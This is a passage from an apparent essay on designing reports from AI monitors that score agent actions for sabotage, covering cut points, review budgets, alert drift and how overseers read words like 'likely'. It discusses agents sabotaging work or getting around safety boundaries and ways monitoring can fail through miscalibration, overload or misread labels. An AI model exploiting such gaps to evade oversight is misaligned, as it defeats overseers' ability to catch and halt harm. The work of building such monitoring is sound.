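| Drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Gritting winter roads | 0.125 |

At a 6% chance of the weather they fear, a raisin grower should act and a road crew should not.

Richardson also measured the value of giving everyone the same yes/no forecast. He used five-day-ahead forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall, for the winter of 2001–02, and expressed their value as a share of what users would save with perfect forecasts. Users with a C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of those savings, but users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. When users were given probabilities and each acted at their own threshold, every user gained more and a much wider range of users benefited. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarsening, because the yes/no forecasts came from a single run of the weather model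 and the probabilities from many runs. But when Richardson turned the probabilities themselves into yes/no forecasts, he found that no single cut point suited every user.

If there are only a few kinds of overseer, a developer can combine all their cut points into one set of categories. The two overseers of agents need four categories, divided at 0.25%, 2.5% and 39%, and each can learn which response goes with which category. With a dozen kinds of overseer, this becomes unwieldy, and it is simpler to send everyone the number and have each recipient's software convert it into their own categories.

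Public warnings cannot be tailored to each recipient. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) accept that no single rule can give a mixed public the greatest possible benefit, and advise agencies to choose thresholds by consulting the people who receive the warnings.

However high the stakes, the lowest category should require no response. In Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, an example service for heavy rain in Sydney has cut points at 10%, 40% and 70%, and a chance below 10% never triggers a warning. The UK Met Office's chart, by contrast, gives a yellow warning to some severe events in its lowest row of likelihood, which has no lower limit. Read literally, it would put the country under a permanent yellow warning, since severe weather is always at least slightly possible. (Taggart and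 Wilke note that the forecasters do in practice wait for some small positive probability.)

### Overseers with evidence of their own

The overseer with 50 at stake has two categories, "log" and "review", and both a 3% case and a 30% case fall under "review". Suppose this overseer learns that the agent asked an engineer before changing the files, and that this is four times likelier if the agent is innocent. The evidence divides the odds of sabotage by four:

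- 3% is odds of 3 to 97, which become 3 to 388, or 0.8%.
- 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 3 to 28, or 9.7%.

With a threshold of 2.5%, the overseer should now log the 3% case but still review the 30% case. Someone who saw only the label "review" on both cases could not tell them apart.

For the overseer with 500 at stake, this evidence changes neither decision, because 0.8% is still above 0.25%. Evidence of guilt does matter. A discovery that is four times as likely if the agent is guilty as if it is innocent raises a 3% probability of guilt to 11%, which still calls for review, and a 30% probability to 63%, which calls for a halt.

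An overseer's private evidence changes the threshold for review, just as a change in stakes does. The overseer with 50 at stake should normally review cases that the monitor puts above 2.5%, but only those above 9.3% after learning that the agent had asked permission. Stakes stay fairly stable from case to case, but private evidence varies, so fixed cut points cannot allow for it. The calculation also assumes that the monitor has not already used the evidence. If it has, the overseer will count the evidence twice, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

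Many medical tests return a number, and the best cutoff between positive and negative depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Pauker and Kassirer's model leaves this out because it treats a test as simply positive or negative. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this dependence makes doctors test too little.

Overseers' own evidence has also been a problem for BI-RADS. Under its older rules, a radiologist who thought a finding was probably benign but wanted a biopsy for other reasons had to move it up to category 4, so the label no longer matched the radiologist's estimate of probability. AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* reports that a later edition let the radiologist keep "probably benign" and recommend the biopsy separately. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 version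 still links findings to recommended management. A monitor's report could likewise give a default response for each category and include a separate field where the overseer records a different choice and the reason for it.

OpenAI's monitor for models that work on long tasks follows everything the agent has done so far and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. A pause is less disruptive than a halt because the user can reverse it, so it makes sense at a lower probability of a violation. A user who knows whether the agent had permission would also benefit from seeing the probability behind the alert.

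### Four ways to divide the same scores

Developers who have not worked out the costs need some other rule for placing cut points. How much the choice matters depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose a calibrated monitor scores 9,000 actions like this:

| Probability of sabotage | Actions | Sabotage expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 |
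| 5% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 |

The overseer has 500 at stake in each case, sees one of three categories, knows the average probability in each, and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Equal-width cut points divide the scale from 0% to 100% into thirds. Equal-count cut points put 3,000 actions in each category. Log-odds cut points are evenly spaced in log-odds between the lowest and highest scores, which spreads out the scores crowded near zero. Decision-based cut points are the action thresholds.

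| Method | Cut points | Reviews | Halts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 33%, 67% | 8,990 | 10 | 12,900 |
| Equal count | Between 0.02% and 0.1%; between 0.1% and 0.2% | 3,000 | 0 | 8,550 |
| Log-odds | 0.39%, 7.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 8,150 |
| Decision-based | 0.25%, 39% | 990 | 10 | 7,940 |

Using exact probabilities also gives 7,940. Equal-width categories do worst because the lowest category holds all but ten of the actions and averages 0.39%, which is just high enough to justify reviewing all of them. The highest category is empty. Equal-count categories use a cut point to separate 0.02% from 0.1%, though the overseer logs actions at both levels, and put 0.2% and 60% in the same category. The overseer reviews everything in that category and never halts anything.

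The log-odds cut points come within 3% of the lowest cost without using information about costs. Their one error is merging the 30% and 60% cases, which average 36%, so the overseer reviews ten actions that should have been halted. They might do worse with other costs, but they are a reasonable stopgap for skewed scores. Equal-width categories are not suitable for such scores, even though thirds of the scale may seem like the natural meaning of "low", "medium" and "high".

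### More cases than reviewers can read

Even the decision-based cut points send 990 of these actions to review, but people at Anthropic read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. When reviewers can read so few, the order in which they read them matters more than the categories.

Suppose the 9,000 actions are already over, so nobody can halt the agents, and 1,000 of the actions exceed the review threshold. If reviewers see the same label on all 1,000 and pick 50 at random, they will find 1.7 cases of sabotage on average. If they instead read the 50 with the highest probabilities of sabotage, they can expect to find 18. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this, as long as the monitor's scores put the cases in the right order.

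If the agents are still running, ranking cases by probability is no longer quite the right way to choose which ones to review. Without a review, the overseer's best response to a 5% case is to log it, at an expected cost of 25. A review reduces that to 6, saving 19. The best response to a 30% case without a review is to halt, at an expected cost of 40, and a review reduces that to 31, saving 9. The overseer should therefore use the 50 reviews on the 5% cases and halt the 30% cases without reviewing them. Reviews save the most where logging and halting have equal expected costs, which is at 8% in this example.

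A fixed cut point also lets the number of alerts drift. If the agents do twice as much work, twice as many actions will exceed 0.25%, and a change in the mix of work can have an even larger effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, across 31,951 hospital stays, 13.6% of the model's predictions reached the alert threshold in patients' first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Some of this difference was appropriate, since 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, but staff on admission wards would still get several times as many alerts per prediction. At the chosen threshold, there were six false alerts for every true one.

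Always reading the top 50 transcripts keeps the workload steady but changes the standard for review from week to week, so people read harmless transcripts in a quiet week and leave dangerous ones unread in a bad one. It is better to keep the cut point fixed, read cases in order of expected benefit, and report how many above the cut point went unread. The first unread case also shows how much another reviewer would be worth. If that case is at 5% and its agent has finished, a review that costs 1 would still have a net benefit of 19.

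Targets can make cut points drift as well. Taggart and colleagues describe the Australian weather bureau's yearly targets for fire warnings, which require forecasters to catch at least 70% of events and keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. If a forecaster has caught plenty of events by late in the year but raised too many false alarms, the best way to meet the targets is to warn only when a fire-weather event is nearly certain. Taggart and colleagues do accept moving thresholds when a budget really is fixed, as in a department that must spend its asset-protection money each year. A monitoring team with a monthly quota for false alarms would face the same temptation as the fire forecasters.

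Developers can save reviewers' time by running automated checks first, starting with the one that uses the least computing. While investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged, about 2%, and the search identified the same four incidents the company already knew of. Each stage has its own cut point. The first can be very low because a false alarm there uses only a little computing, while a false alarm at the last stage uses up one of a person's 50 readings.

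### Cases on either side of a boundary

With a cut point at 39%, an overseer reviews a case at 38% and halts the agent in a case at 40%, but the wrong choice would add little expected loss in either case. Halting has an expected loss of 40 in both, while reviewing has an expected loss of 39 at 38% and 41 at 40%. Near this cut point, the wrong choice adds 1 to the expected loss for each percentage point between the case and the cut point, so a monitor that is off by 3 percentage points adds at most 3.

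The boundary at 0.25% is more troublesome because many actions are close to it. If the monitor's calibration worsens and it scores 2,000 actions at 0.3% instead of 0.2%, each needless review wastes only 0.2, or 400 in total, but the number of reviews triples from 990 to 2,990. Before adopting a boundary, a developer should check how many cases lie just below it.

Arguments about borderline cases are seldom worth much time. A former analyst, writing for The Cipher Brief, recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely", when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. If the customer would act the same way on either word, the debate doesn't affect the decision. If 80% really is the threshold for changing actions, the two actions are probably about equally good when analysts can't tell which side of it a case falls on.

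An overseer who sees only the category labels cannot tell that cases at 38% and 40%, which have different labels, are nearly identical, or that cases at 1% and 38%, which share a label, are far apart. Showing the probability beside the category solves this problem, as does marking cases close to a cut point.

If a monitor rescores a running agent after every step, a score that wavers around 39% would also cause the agent to be halted and restarted repeatedly. Forecasters have a similar problem when they issue warnings early and then withdraw them, and Taggart and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for early warnings. For an agent, the developer could set separate thresholds for stopping and restarting, so that the overseer halts it above 39% but lets it resume only when the probability has fallen below, say, 25%.

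Borderline cases also distort tests of a report if the tester only counts how many cases ended up in the right category. A 38% case and a 0.1% case wrongly placed in "halt" would each count as one error, although the first adds a loss of 1 and the second adds a loss of 39.5. Taggart and colleagues offer a score for weather warnings that reduces the penalty when the rainfall was close to the boundary. For a monitor whose losses are known, the tester can penalize each misplaced case by the extra loss from the response it led to.

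## How people read words of probability

After choosing cut points, a developer has to label the categories. Words such as "unlikely" and "likely" are the obvious choice because everyone knows them and they fit into a sentence. Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on such words since the 1960s, so a developer can predict fairly well the average meaning readers will give a word. But an individual overseer's interpretation may be far from the average, and people also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes.

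### Averages and spreads

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people, mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers, assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, although the questions, instructions and contexts differed. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and covered 35 expressions. For 29 of them, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. These findings are compatible because a difference of a few percentage points can be both modest and statistically clear.

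A much larger set of answers comes from an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. More than 5,000 people gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases. The table takes the quiz results from Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, and the older averages from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combined three earlier studies with Vogel's pooled figures. These averages are rough, partly because Vogel's pool already included one of the three studies.

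| Phrase | Older studies, average | Quiz, average | Quiz, standard deviation | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 94% | 5.8 | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 85% ("very likely") | 85% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Likely | 66% | 73% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Probable | 68% | 71% | 12.0 | 60–85% |
| Better than even | 58% | 58% | 6.8 | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | – | 57% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
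| About even | 50% ("tossup") | 50% | 3.7 | 50% |
| Might happen | – | 40% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 15% | 13% | 11.6 | 1–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 12% ("very unlikely") | 9% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| Remote chance | 7% ("remote") | 9% | 9.9 | 1–20% |
| Almost no chance | – | 4% | 6.0 | 1–10% |

The quiz takers chose to take part, and most were well-educated native English speakers, so the general public may disagree more. Some of the spread, though, comes from carelessness. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, to remove misreadings such as taking "highly unlikely" for "highly likely". Thimons's figures include those answers.

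Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" to a word of probability, or negating it, roughly halves its distance from the nearest end of the scale. The quiz results fit this rule well. "Likely" averaged 72.6%, which is 27.4 points short of certainty. Halving that gap puts "highly likely" at about 86%, and the quiz average was 85%. Halving the average for "unlikely" gives 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and the actual average was 9.2%. For negation, the rule predicts that "improbable" should be half as far from 0% as "probable" is from 100%, or 14.3%, and the quiz average was 13.4%. The rule is less accurate for "unlikely", predicting 13.7% when the average was 19%.

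### Same order, different numbers

People mostly agree on which phrases convey a higher probability. When quiz takers compared phrases in pairs, none of them thought "almost no chance" conveyed a higher probability than "will happen". They disagreed about phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "could happen" and "might happen", on which they split almost evenly.

People differ widely in the numbers they attach to words of probability. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz studied 115 American psychology students, whose readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

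*Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* found large but stable differences between individuals. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people who each use probability words fairly consistently but mean different things by them.

Words of probability can rank cases for an overseer more reliably than they can convey a probability to compare with an action threshold. A company with a small team of overseers could ask each of them what the words mean and translate accordingly, which nobody could do for the readers of a public warning.

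Whether the disagreement does harm depends on where the cut points are. Suppose an overseer should log an action below 0.25%, review it between 0.25% and 39%, and halt the agent above 39%. The middle 80% of readings run from 5% to 30% for "unlikely" and from 60% to 85% for "likely". Within those ranges, everyone who read "unlikely" would review the action and everyone who read "likely" would halt the agent, so both words would work quite well despite the disagreement. "Might happen" would not, because some readers would take it to mean 15% and review the action, while others would take it to mean 60% and halt the agent.

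No phrase in the quiz works for the lowest category. About nine people in ten read even "almost no chance" as 1% or more, which is at least four times the cut point for review. An overseer who read the phrase that way and followed the thresholds would review everything. The quiz may exaggerate this problem, since people like round numbers (more than half the answers were multiples of 10) and few will think to write 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The pooled studies have a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. Vogel and colleagues' average for "impossible" is 7.2%, while Mosteller and Youtz's is 1%. Answers can't go below zero, so a few stray high ones can raise an average.

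### How well a number fits a word

A single reader will also accept a range of probabilities for the same word, and one number per word doesn't capture this vagueness. A membership function does, by rating how well the word fits each probability from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest probability that each of seven terms could mean, and drew a triangle through the three answers. The triangle's height at each probability is the membership value, which measures how well that probability fits the term. Suppose an overseer says "unlikely" could mean anything from 10% to 40%, with 25% as the best match. The membership value rises in a straight line from 0 at 10% to 1 at 25%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 40%. At 15%, a third of the way from 10% to 25%, it is 0.33.

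If the same overseer says that "very unlikely" runs from 0% to 20% and fits best at 5%, its value at 15% is also 0.33. The two lines cross there, so 15% is this overseer's natural cut point, with "very unlikely" fitting better below it and "unlikely" fitting better above it.

Averaging several people's functions can hide what each person means by a word. Suppose a second overseer thinks that "unlikely" covers 0% to 20% and fits best at 10%. At 10%, the second overseer's value is 1 and the first's is 0, so the average is 0.5. At 25% the values are reversed and the average is again 0.5, which is the highest it gets. The averaged curve makes it look as if "unlikely" never fits any probability well, although each overseer has a clear idea of what it means.

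The more thorough way to measure a membership function is to ask participants how well a word fits many different probabilities, which takes a lot of their time. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* checked its functions and found that they predicted judgments the same people made in a separate task.

### Why "possible" is a poor label

Mosteller and Youtz found that averages are stable except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities people give for "possible" range from 17% to 89% in the research, with an average of 42%.

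The likely cause is that "possible" has two ordinary uses. It can mean only that something is not impossible, which is true of both a 1% chance and a 99% chance, or it can mean that something has a real prospect of happening. A doctor who tells a patient that a cure is "possible" may mean 5%, and the patient may understand 70%. This ambiguity gave Kent a reason to reserve "possible", without a modifier, for cases where nobody could estimate the odds.

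With the cut points above, an overseer who reads "possible sabotage" as 17% will review the action, and one who reads it as 89% will halt the agent. Using the average reading doesn't solve this, because 42% falls just inside the range for halting and the writer may have meant 2%.

Adding an adjective to "possibility" does not make people agree on what it means. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers of any phrase in the quiz. In British government assessments, it officially means 40% to 50%. Although 2,018 of the 5,174 quiz takers said they lived in the United Kingdom, the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%.

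### Words for rare events

The quiz asked about phrases on their own, but a monitor's label describes a particular event, and the event affects how people read the label. The experiments on this effect used statements from people, such as doctors and forecasters, so what follows about AI monitors is inference.

People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, ran two experiments. In one, professional weather forecasters judged statements about medical situations. In the other, students judged matched forecasts about pairs of similar events, one of which a separate group had already rated as more probable. Readings of neutral words such as "possible", and of words for higher probabilities, rose strongly with the base rate, while readings of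 words for low probabilities changed much less. The students' readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate.

Overseers who average a word's meaning with the base rate would read "sabotage is likely" as a lower probability than the monitor meant, because sabotage is rare. Suppose an overseer takes "likely" to mean 70%, knows that about 0.1% of actions are sabotage, and, for illustration, gives the two figures equal weight. The overseer arrives at about 35%, which is below the cut point for halting, and so reviews an action that should have been stopped. This counts the base rate twice, because a calibrated monitor's 70% already accounts for it.

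"Unlikely" would keep roughly its usual meaning, so the high and low labels would end up closer together than the developer intended. Switching to numbers might not fully solve this problem. In other experiments, people read a forecast of exactly 70% and rated how certain they felt on scales without numbers, and their ratings varied with the event.

### Words for severe events

Severe events tend to be rare, so comparing a fatal disease with a cold changes both the severity and the base rate. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, showed that, in addition to the effect of the base rate, people read a word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Harris and Corner (2011), who studied warnings about environmental risks, likewise found higher readings for very bad outcomes than for more neutral ones.

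When "likely" describes sabotage, the rarity of sabotage lowers the probability people take the word to mean, and its severity raises it. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger for an overseer, and Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained. Developers would find this harder to correct for than a consistent bias.

The severity of an event also affects how writers describe its probability. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, compared a hurricane with snow flurries to study how an event's size influences the language of forecasts. People used to forecasters who choose words partly by the stakes may misread software that uses "unlikely" for every case in the same probability band, whether the agent has deleted a log file or a customer database.

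Readers may also be unsure how bad an outcome a probability word refers to. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen) cites earlier findings that people tend to link words such as "possible" and "unlikely" to extreme amounts. If a monitor reports that "data loss is possible", an overseer could reasonably wonder whether the probability applies to any loss at all or only to the largest one. The monitor's report should specify the outcome.

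"Risk" is especially ambiguous because it covers both probability and severity. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed calling a medical risk "high" above 1%, "moderate" between 0.01% and 1%, and "low" below 0.01%. But students and doctors surveyed by Berry and colleagues in 2004 took "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50% and "low risk" about 5% to 10%. A reader could therefore take a "low risk" on Calman's scale to be at least 500 times as probable as he meant. Calman's bands would suit a monitor that mostly produces tiny probabilities, but his "high" and "low" labels would both cause needless alarm. An overseer who expected 40% of "high risk" cases to be bad might later stop taking the label seriously after finding that only a few were.

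### Hedges as tact

One explanation for the severity effect is that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news. A doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking it probably is, and keep "probably" for cases that are almost certain. A patient who knows this habit will take either word to mean a higher probability than it usually does.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) tested whether people hear words of probability as tactful, using deafness and insomnia, which are about equally common but differ in seriousness. People read "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness. The base rate cannot explain this difference, but tact can, because speakers have more reason to be gentle about deafness. Later work by Juanchich and Sirota found that patients often recognise such understatement correctly. When the speaker and the listener make different assumptions, however,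 patients can misjudge the risk. They will be too frightened if they read tact into a literal "possibly", and not frightened enough if they take a tactful "possibly" literally.

It is hard to predict how overseers would interpret a monitor's hedges. People hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status and when the consequences are serious, and both conditions hold when a monitor reports possible sabotage to its human supervisor. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that people may intuitively attribute human motives for hedging to language models. An overseer who did so would read "possible sabotage" as "probable sabotage", while one who saw the monitor as a measuring instrument would take the words literally. If software picks the label from a fixed list, the developer can at least assure overseers that the wording is never softened, which would be harder to do if the model wrote its own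 sentences.

### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call the difference "directionality". "A small chance of sabotage" draws attention to the sabotage, while "sabotage is unlikely" draws attention to its absence.

In one test, people complete a sentence explaining why someone has "a chance" of winning a tennis match, and they mention her strengths. If the sentence instead says it is "uncertain" that she will win, they mention her opponent's strengths. People usually give reasons why an event might happen even when the phrase describes a low probability, such as "a slight possibility".

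In 1999 Teigen and Brun showed that this affects advice. Participants read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment, and said whether she should try it.

| What participants read about the treatment | Share who recommended it |
|---|---|
| "Some possibility" that it would help | Nearly all |
| A numerical probability | 58% |
| "Quite uncertain" that it would help | One third |

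People generally take both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%, so the difference in probability is too small to explain the gap. The experiment supports the worry in Kent's footnote that a reader who sees "improbable" for something with a 30% chance will dismiss it.

For a rare and severe event, the most important effect on people's reading is probably whether a phrase makes them think of reasons the event might happen or reasons it might not. Most official scales use negative phrases, such as "unlikely", for everything below 50%. A 5% chance of sabotage is well above the threshold for review, but calling it "unlikely" leads the overseer to think of reasons why nothing is wrong. "A small chance of sabotage" would be more likely to prompt the review. The same wording would be a mistake for cases below the threshold, where it would send overseers looking for sabotage in thousands of harmless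 transcripts. A developer could choose positive or negative wording for each label to match the recommended response, as long as overseers know that the wording conveys a recommendation.

Negative wording may also make the evidence look weaker. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change recommends terms such as "unlikely" for outcomes with a low probability. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) found in eight experiments with 4,150 participants that people thought there was less scientific consensus behind outcomes described this way than behind those with "a small probability". An overseer might similarly take "sabotage is unlikely" as a sign that the monitor had little evidence, when it had good evidence for a 5% estimate.

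A phrase's direction, positive or negative, also matters when an overseer receives several reports. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021) found that when two financial analysts each call a gain "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". Later experiments found the reverse with negative phrases. When two advisers both say that a rise is "not completely certain", people think it less probable than either adviser suggested. Becoming more confident than either report suggests makes sense if the reports are based on separate evidence. But AI judges share many of their errors, so an overseer who sees "likely" from two monitors should usually become only slightly more confident.

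People also choose between positive and negative phrases to show which way an estimate has moved. They tend to call an event "probable" when the estimate has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" when it has fallen from 90% to 60%. If a monitor rescores an agent after every step and the label changes to "not certain", the overseer may infer that suspicion is falling, even if it has just risen. Using one phrase per category avoids such accidental hints, and the monitor's report can show the previous score if the trend matters.

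### The missing word for 30%

Reagan and colleagues found that people generally read positive expressions of probability as closer to 50% than their negatives, except for expressions that use the word "chance". In the quiz, "likely" averaged 23 points above 50% and "unlikely" 31 points below it. "Probable" averaged 21 points above and "improbable" 37 points below.

An official list that gives "likely" and "unlikely" symmetrical bands therefore poorly matches how people read one of them. ODNI's list defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45% and "likely" as 55% to 80%. The average quiz taker put "unlikely" at 19%, just below its band, and "likely" well within its band.

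This leaves a gap between about 20% and 45%. People place "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" there, but all three average about 40% and have some of the widest spreads in the quiz. English has no common, well-understood phrase for a 30% chance. The Chiefs needed one in 1961 and chose "a fair chance", which averages 51% in Duan and colleagues' table. A monitor's developer will have the same difficulty, since overseers often have something to decide when the probability is 30%.

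People also have more positive phrases to choose from. Studies that ask people to translate phrases into numbers typically list two or three times as many positive phrases as negative ones, and the imbalance is even larger in what people say spontaneously.

### Professionals and other languages

People who use probability words every day can still disagree about what they mean. Weather forecasters learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, but Wintle and colleagues note that forecasters' readings vary as much as other people's when the context changes, as it did in the experiment with medical statements. Kent's colleagues, who wrote intelligence estimates, disagreed just as much about "a serious possibility".

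Professionals also underestimate how much they disagree. Brun and Teigen (1988) asked doctors for a range, for each of 14 phrases, that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges contained less than 65%. A systematic review, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, found only five terms that both healthcare professionals and laypeople read reliably. An overseer and the developer who wrote the labels may each feel sure of what "likely" means, and so see no reason to check that they agree.

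Evidence is mixed on whether translating words of probability into another language changes the numbers people give them. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies in which translation had only mild effects. But Vogel and colleagues describe a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants gave considerably different numbers for 23 expressions, though they ranked them in a fairly stable order. The differences between Americans and British people are tiny. Kucharski estimates that an American's number for a phrase is about 1.03 times a British person's, which would turn 70% into roughly 72%.

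Teigen, Brun and others have demonstrated directionality in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese. It seems to depend on how well someone knows the language, because Chinese-English bilinguals showed stronger effects in their native language. On an international team of overseers, "unlikely" may therefore reassure native English speakers most.

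## Words, numbers or both

A developer who wants to prevent these misreadings can publish a key to the words, print numbers beside them, or leave the words out. Suppose a monitor puts the probability of sabotage at 12%. With ODNI's bands, the report could take five forms:

| Format | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Word alone | "very unlikely" |
| Word with a key elsewhere | "very unlikely", with a link to a table of definitions |
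| Word with its range | "very unlikely (5–20%)" |
| Range alone | "5–20%" |
| Point probability | "12%" |

Only the last of the five formats gives the overseer the number the monitor computed. Most of the evidence on how well people understand them comes from intelligence and climate reports, whose readers had to work out what a human author meant.

### Where to put the key

In their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups also had either a link to ODNI's table, a pop-up that showed the word's probability range when they pointed at it, or the range in brackets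 after the word.

The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. They divided the stretch that the two ranges share by the whole stretch that they cover:

overlap = (lower of the two upper ends − higher of the two lower ends) / (higher of the two upper ends − lower of the two lower ends)

Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%. The official range is 5% to 20%, so the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, which gives an overlap score of 10/19, or 53%. Ranges that don't meet get a negative score. A reader who answers 30% to 50% scores (20 − 30)/(50 − 5), or −22%.

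| Format | Participants | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 236 | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 225 | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 232 | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, largely because people ignored them. Only 47% of the link group opened the table, and those who did opened it for two of the eight sentences on average. In the pop-up group, 46% reported using the feature, for 4.5 sentences on average, even though the instructions pointed it out. Among people who used the link or pop-up at least once, the overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up. Even these people, who may have been more careful readers to begin with, did much worse than the group with brackets.

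An overseer who sees the same few labels every day could learn the key, but participants who read eight sentences had little chance to. The experiment may therefore underrate how well a separate key works for regular users. It also makes ranges in brackets look easy to use, because participants could copy the answer from the sentence in front of them, though 18% of their best estimates still fell outside the printed range.

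### A fairer measure of agreement

The overlap formula penalises readers for being precise. The official range for "likely" is 55% to 80%, and a reader who takes it to mean 60% to 75% scores only 60%, although the whole answer lies inside the official range. An analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability is somewhere in that range, so this reader has understood the word correctly.

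Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) with a different measure, the share of the reader's range that lies inside the official range. The reader who says 60% to 75% now scores 100%. The one who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% scores 71%, because 10 of those 14 points are inside the official range. They also dropped 190 answers in which the lowest estimate was above the highest, which Wintle and colleagues had kept after reordering the estimates, and stopped counting some missing answers as zero.

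| Format | Original overlap | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% |
| Linked table | 39% | 60% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

All the scores rose, but brackets kept nearly the same lead over words alone (31 points instead of 34). The linked table, which is closest to what intelligence agencies do, gained 9 points over words alone. The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal for judging how well people understand official terms, but very little for choosing a format.

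Mandel and Irwin nevertheless hesitate to recommend putting numerical ranges in brackets after the words, because a reader may mistake the definition of a word for the author's margin of error. If a monitor computes 57% and its report reads "likely (55–80%)", an overseer could conclude that the monitor had narrowed the probability to that range. The range is the same for every case labelled "likely", however uncertain the monitor's estimate is.

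### Climate reports and overlapping ranges

The four-format experiment built on work by David Budescu and colleagues on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use a similar list of terms. As Wintle and colleagues recount, Budescu's team gave people eight sentences from the panel's reports, with the definitions either linked or in brackets. Brackets raised consistency with the panel's definitions from 27% to 40%. People followed the link only one time in eight. In another study, 21% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges with no key, 19% with a separate table and 30% with brackets.

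These figures are much lower than those for ODNI's terms, partly because the panel's definitions overlap. "Likely" means above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%, so a 95% chance is both. But a reader may reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90%, since an author who meant a higher probability could have written "very likely". The same problem occurs at the low end, where "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

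Open-ended definitions also seem to do harm. Harris and colleagues found that people's readings stayed closer to 50% when a definition gave one limit ("below 33%") than when it gave both ("0–33%"). In one of Budescu's studies, the average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were 44% and 54%, only 10 points apart. A monitor's bands should not overlap, and its report should give both limits of each.

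### Building a lexicon from readers' own meanings

Organisations usually choose their terms and ranges in committee. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead derived the ranges from what readers already think the words mean. Their method, as they used it for intelligence terms, has five steps:

1. Recruit people like the intended readers. The researchers used 34 Canadian intelligence analysts.
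2. Ask how well each phrase fits a series of probabilities. The analysts rated eight phrases against 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
3. Average the ratings for each phrase, which gives a curve (the membership function described in the previous section).
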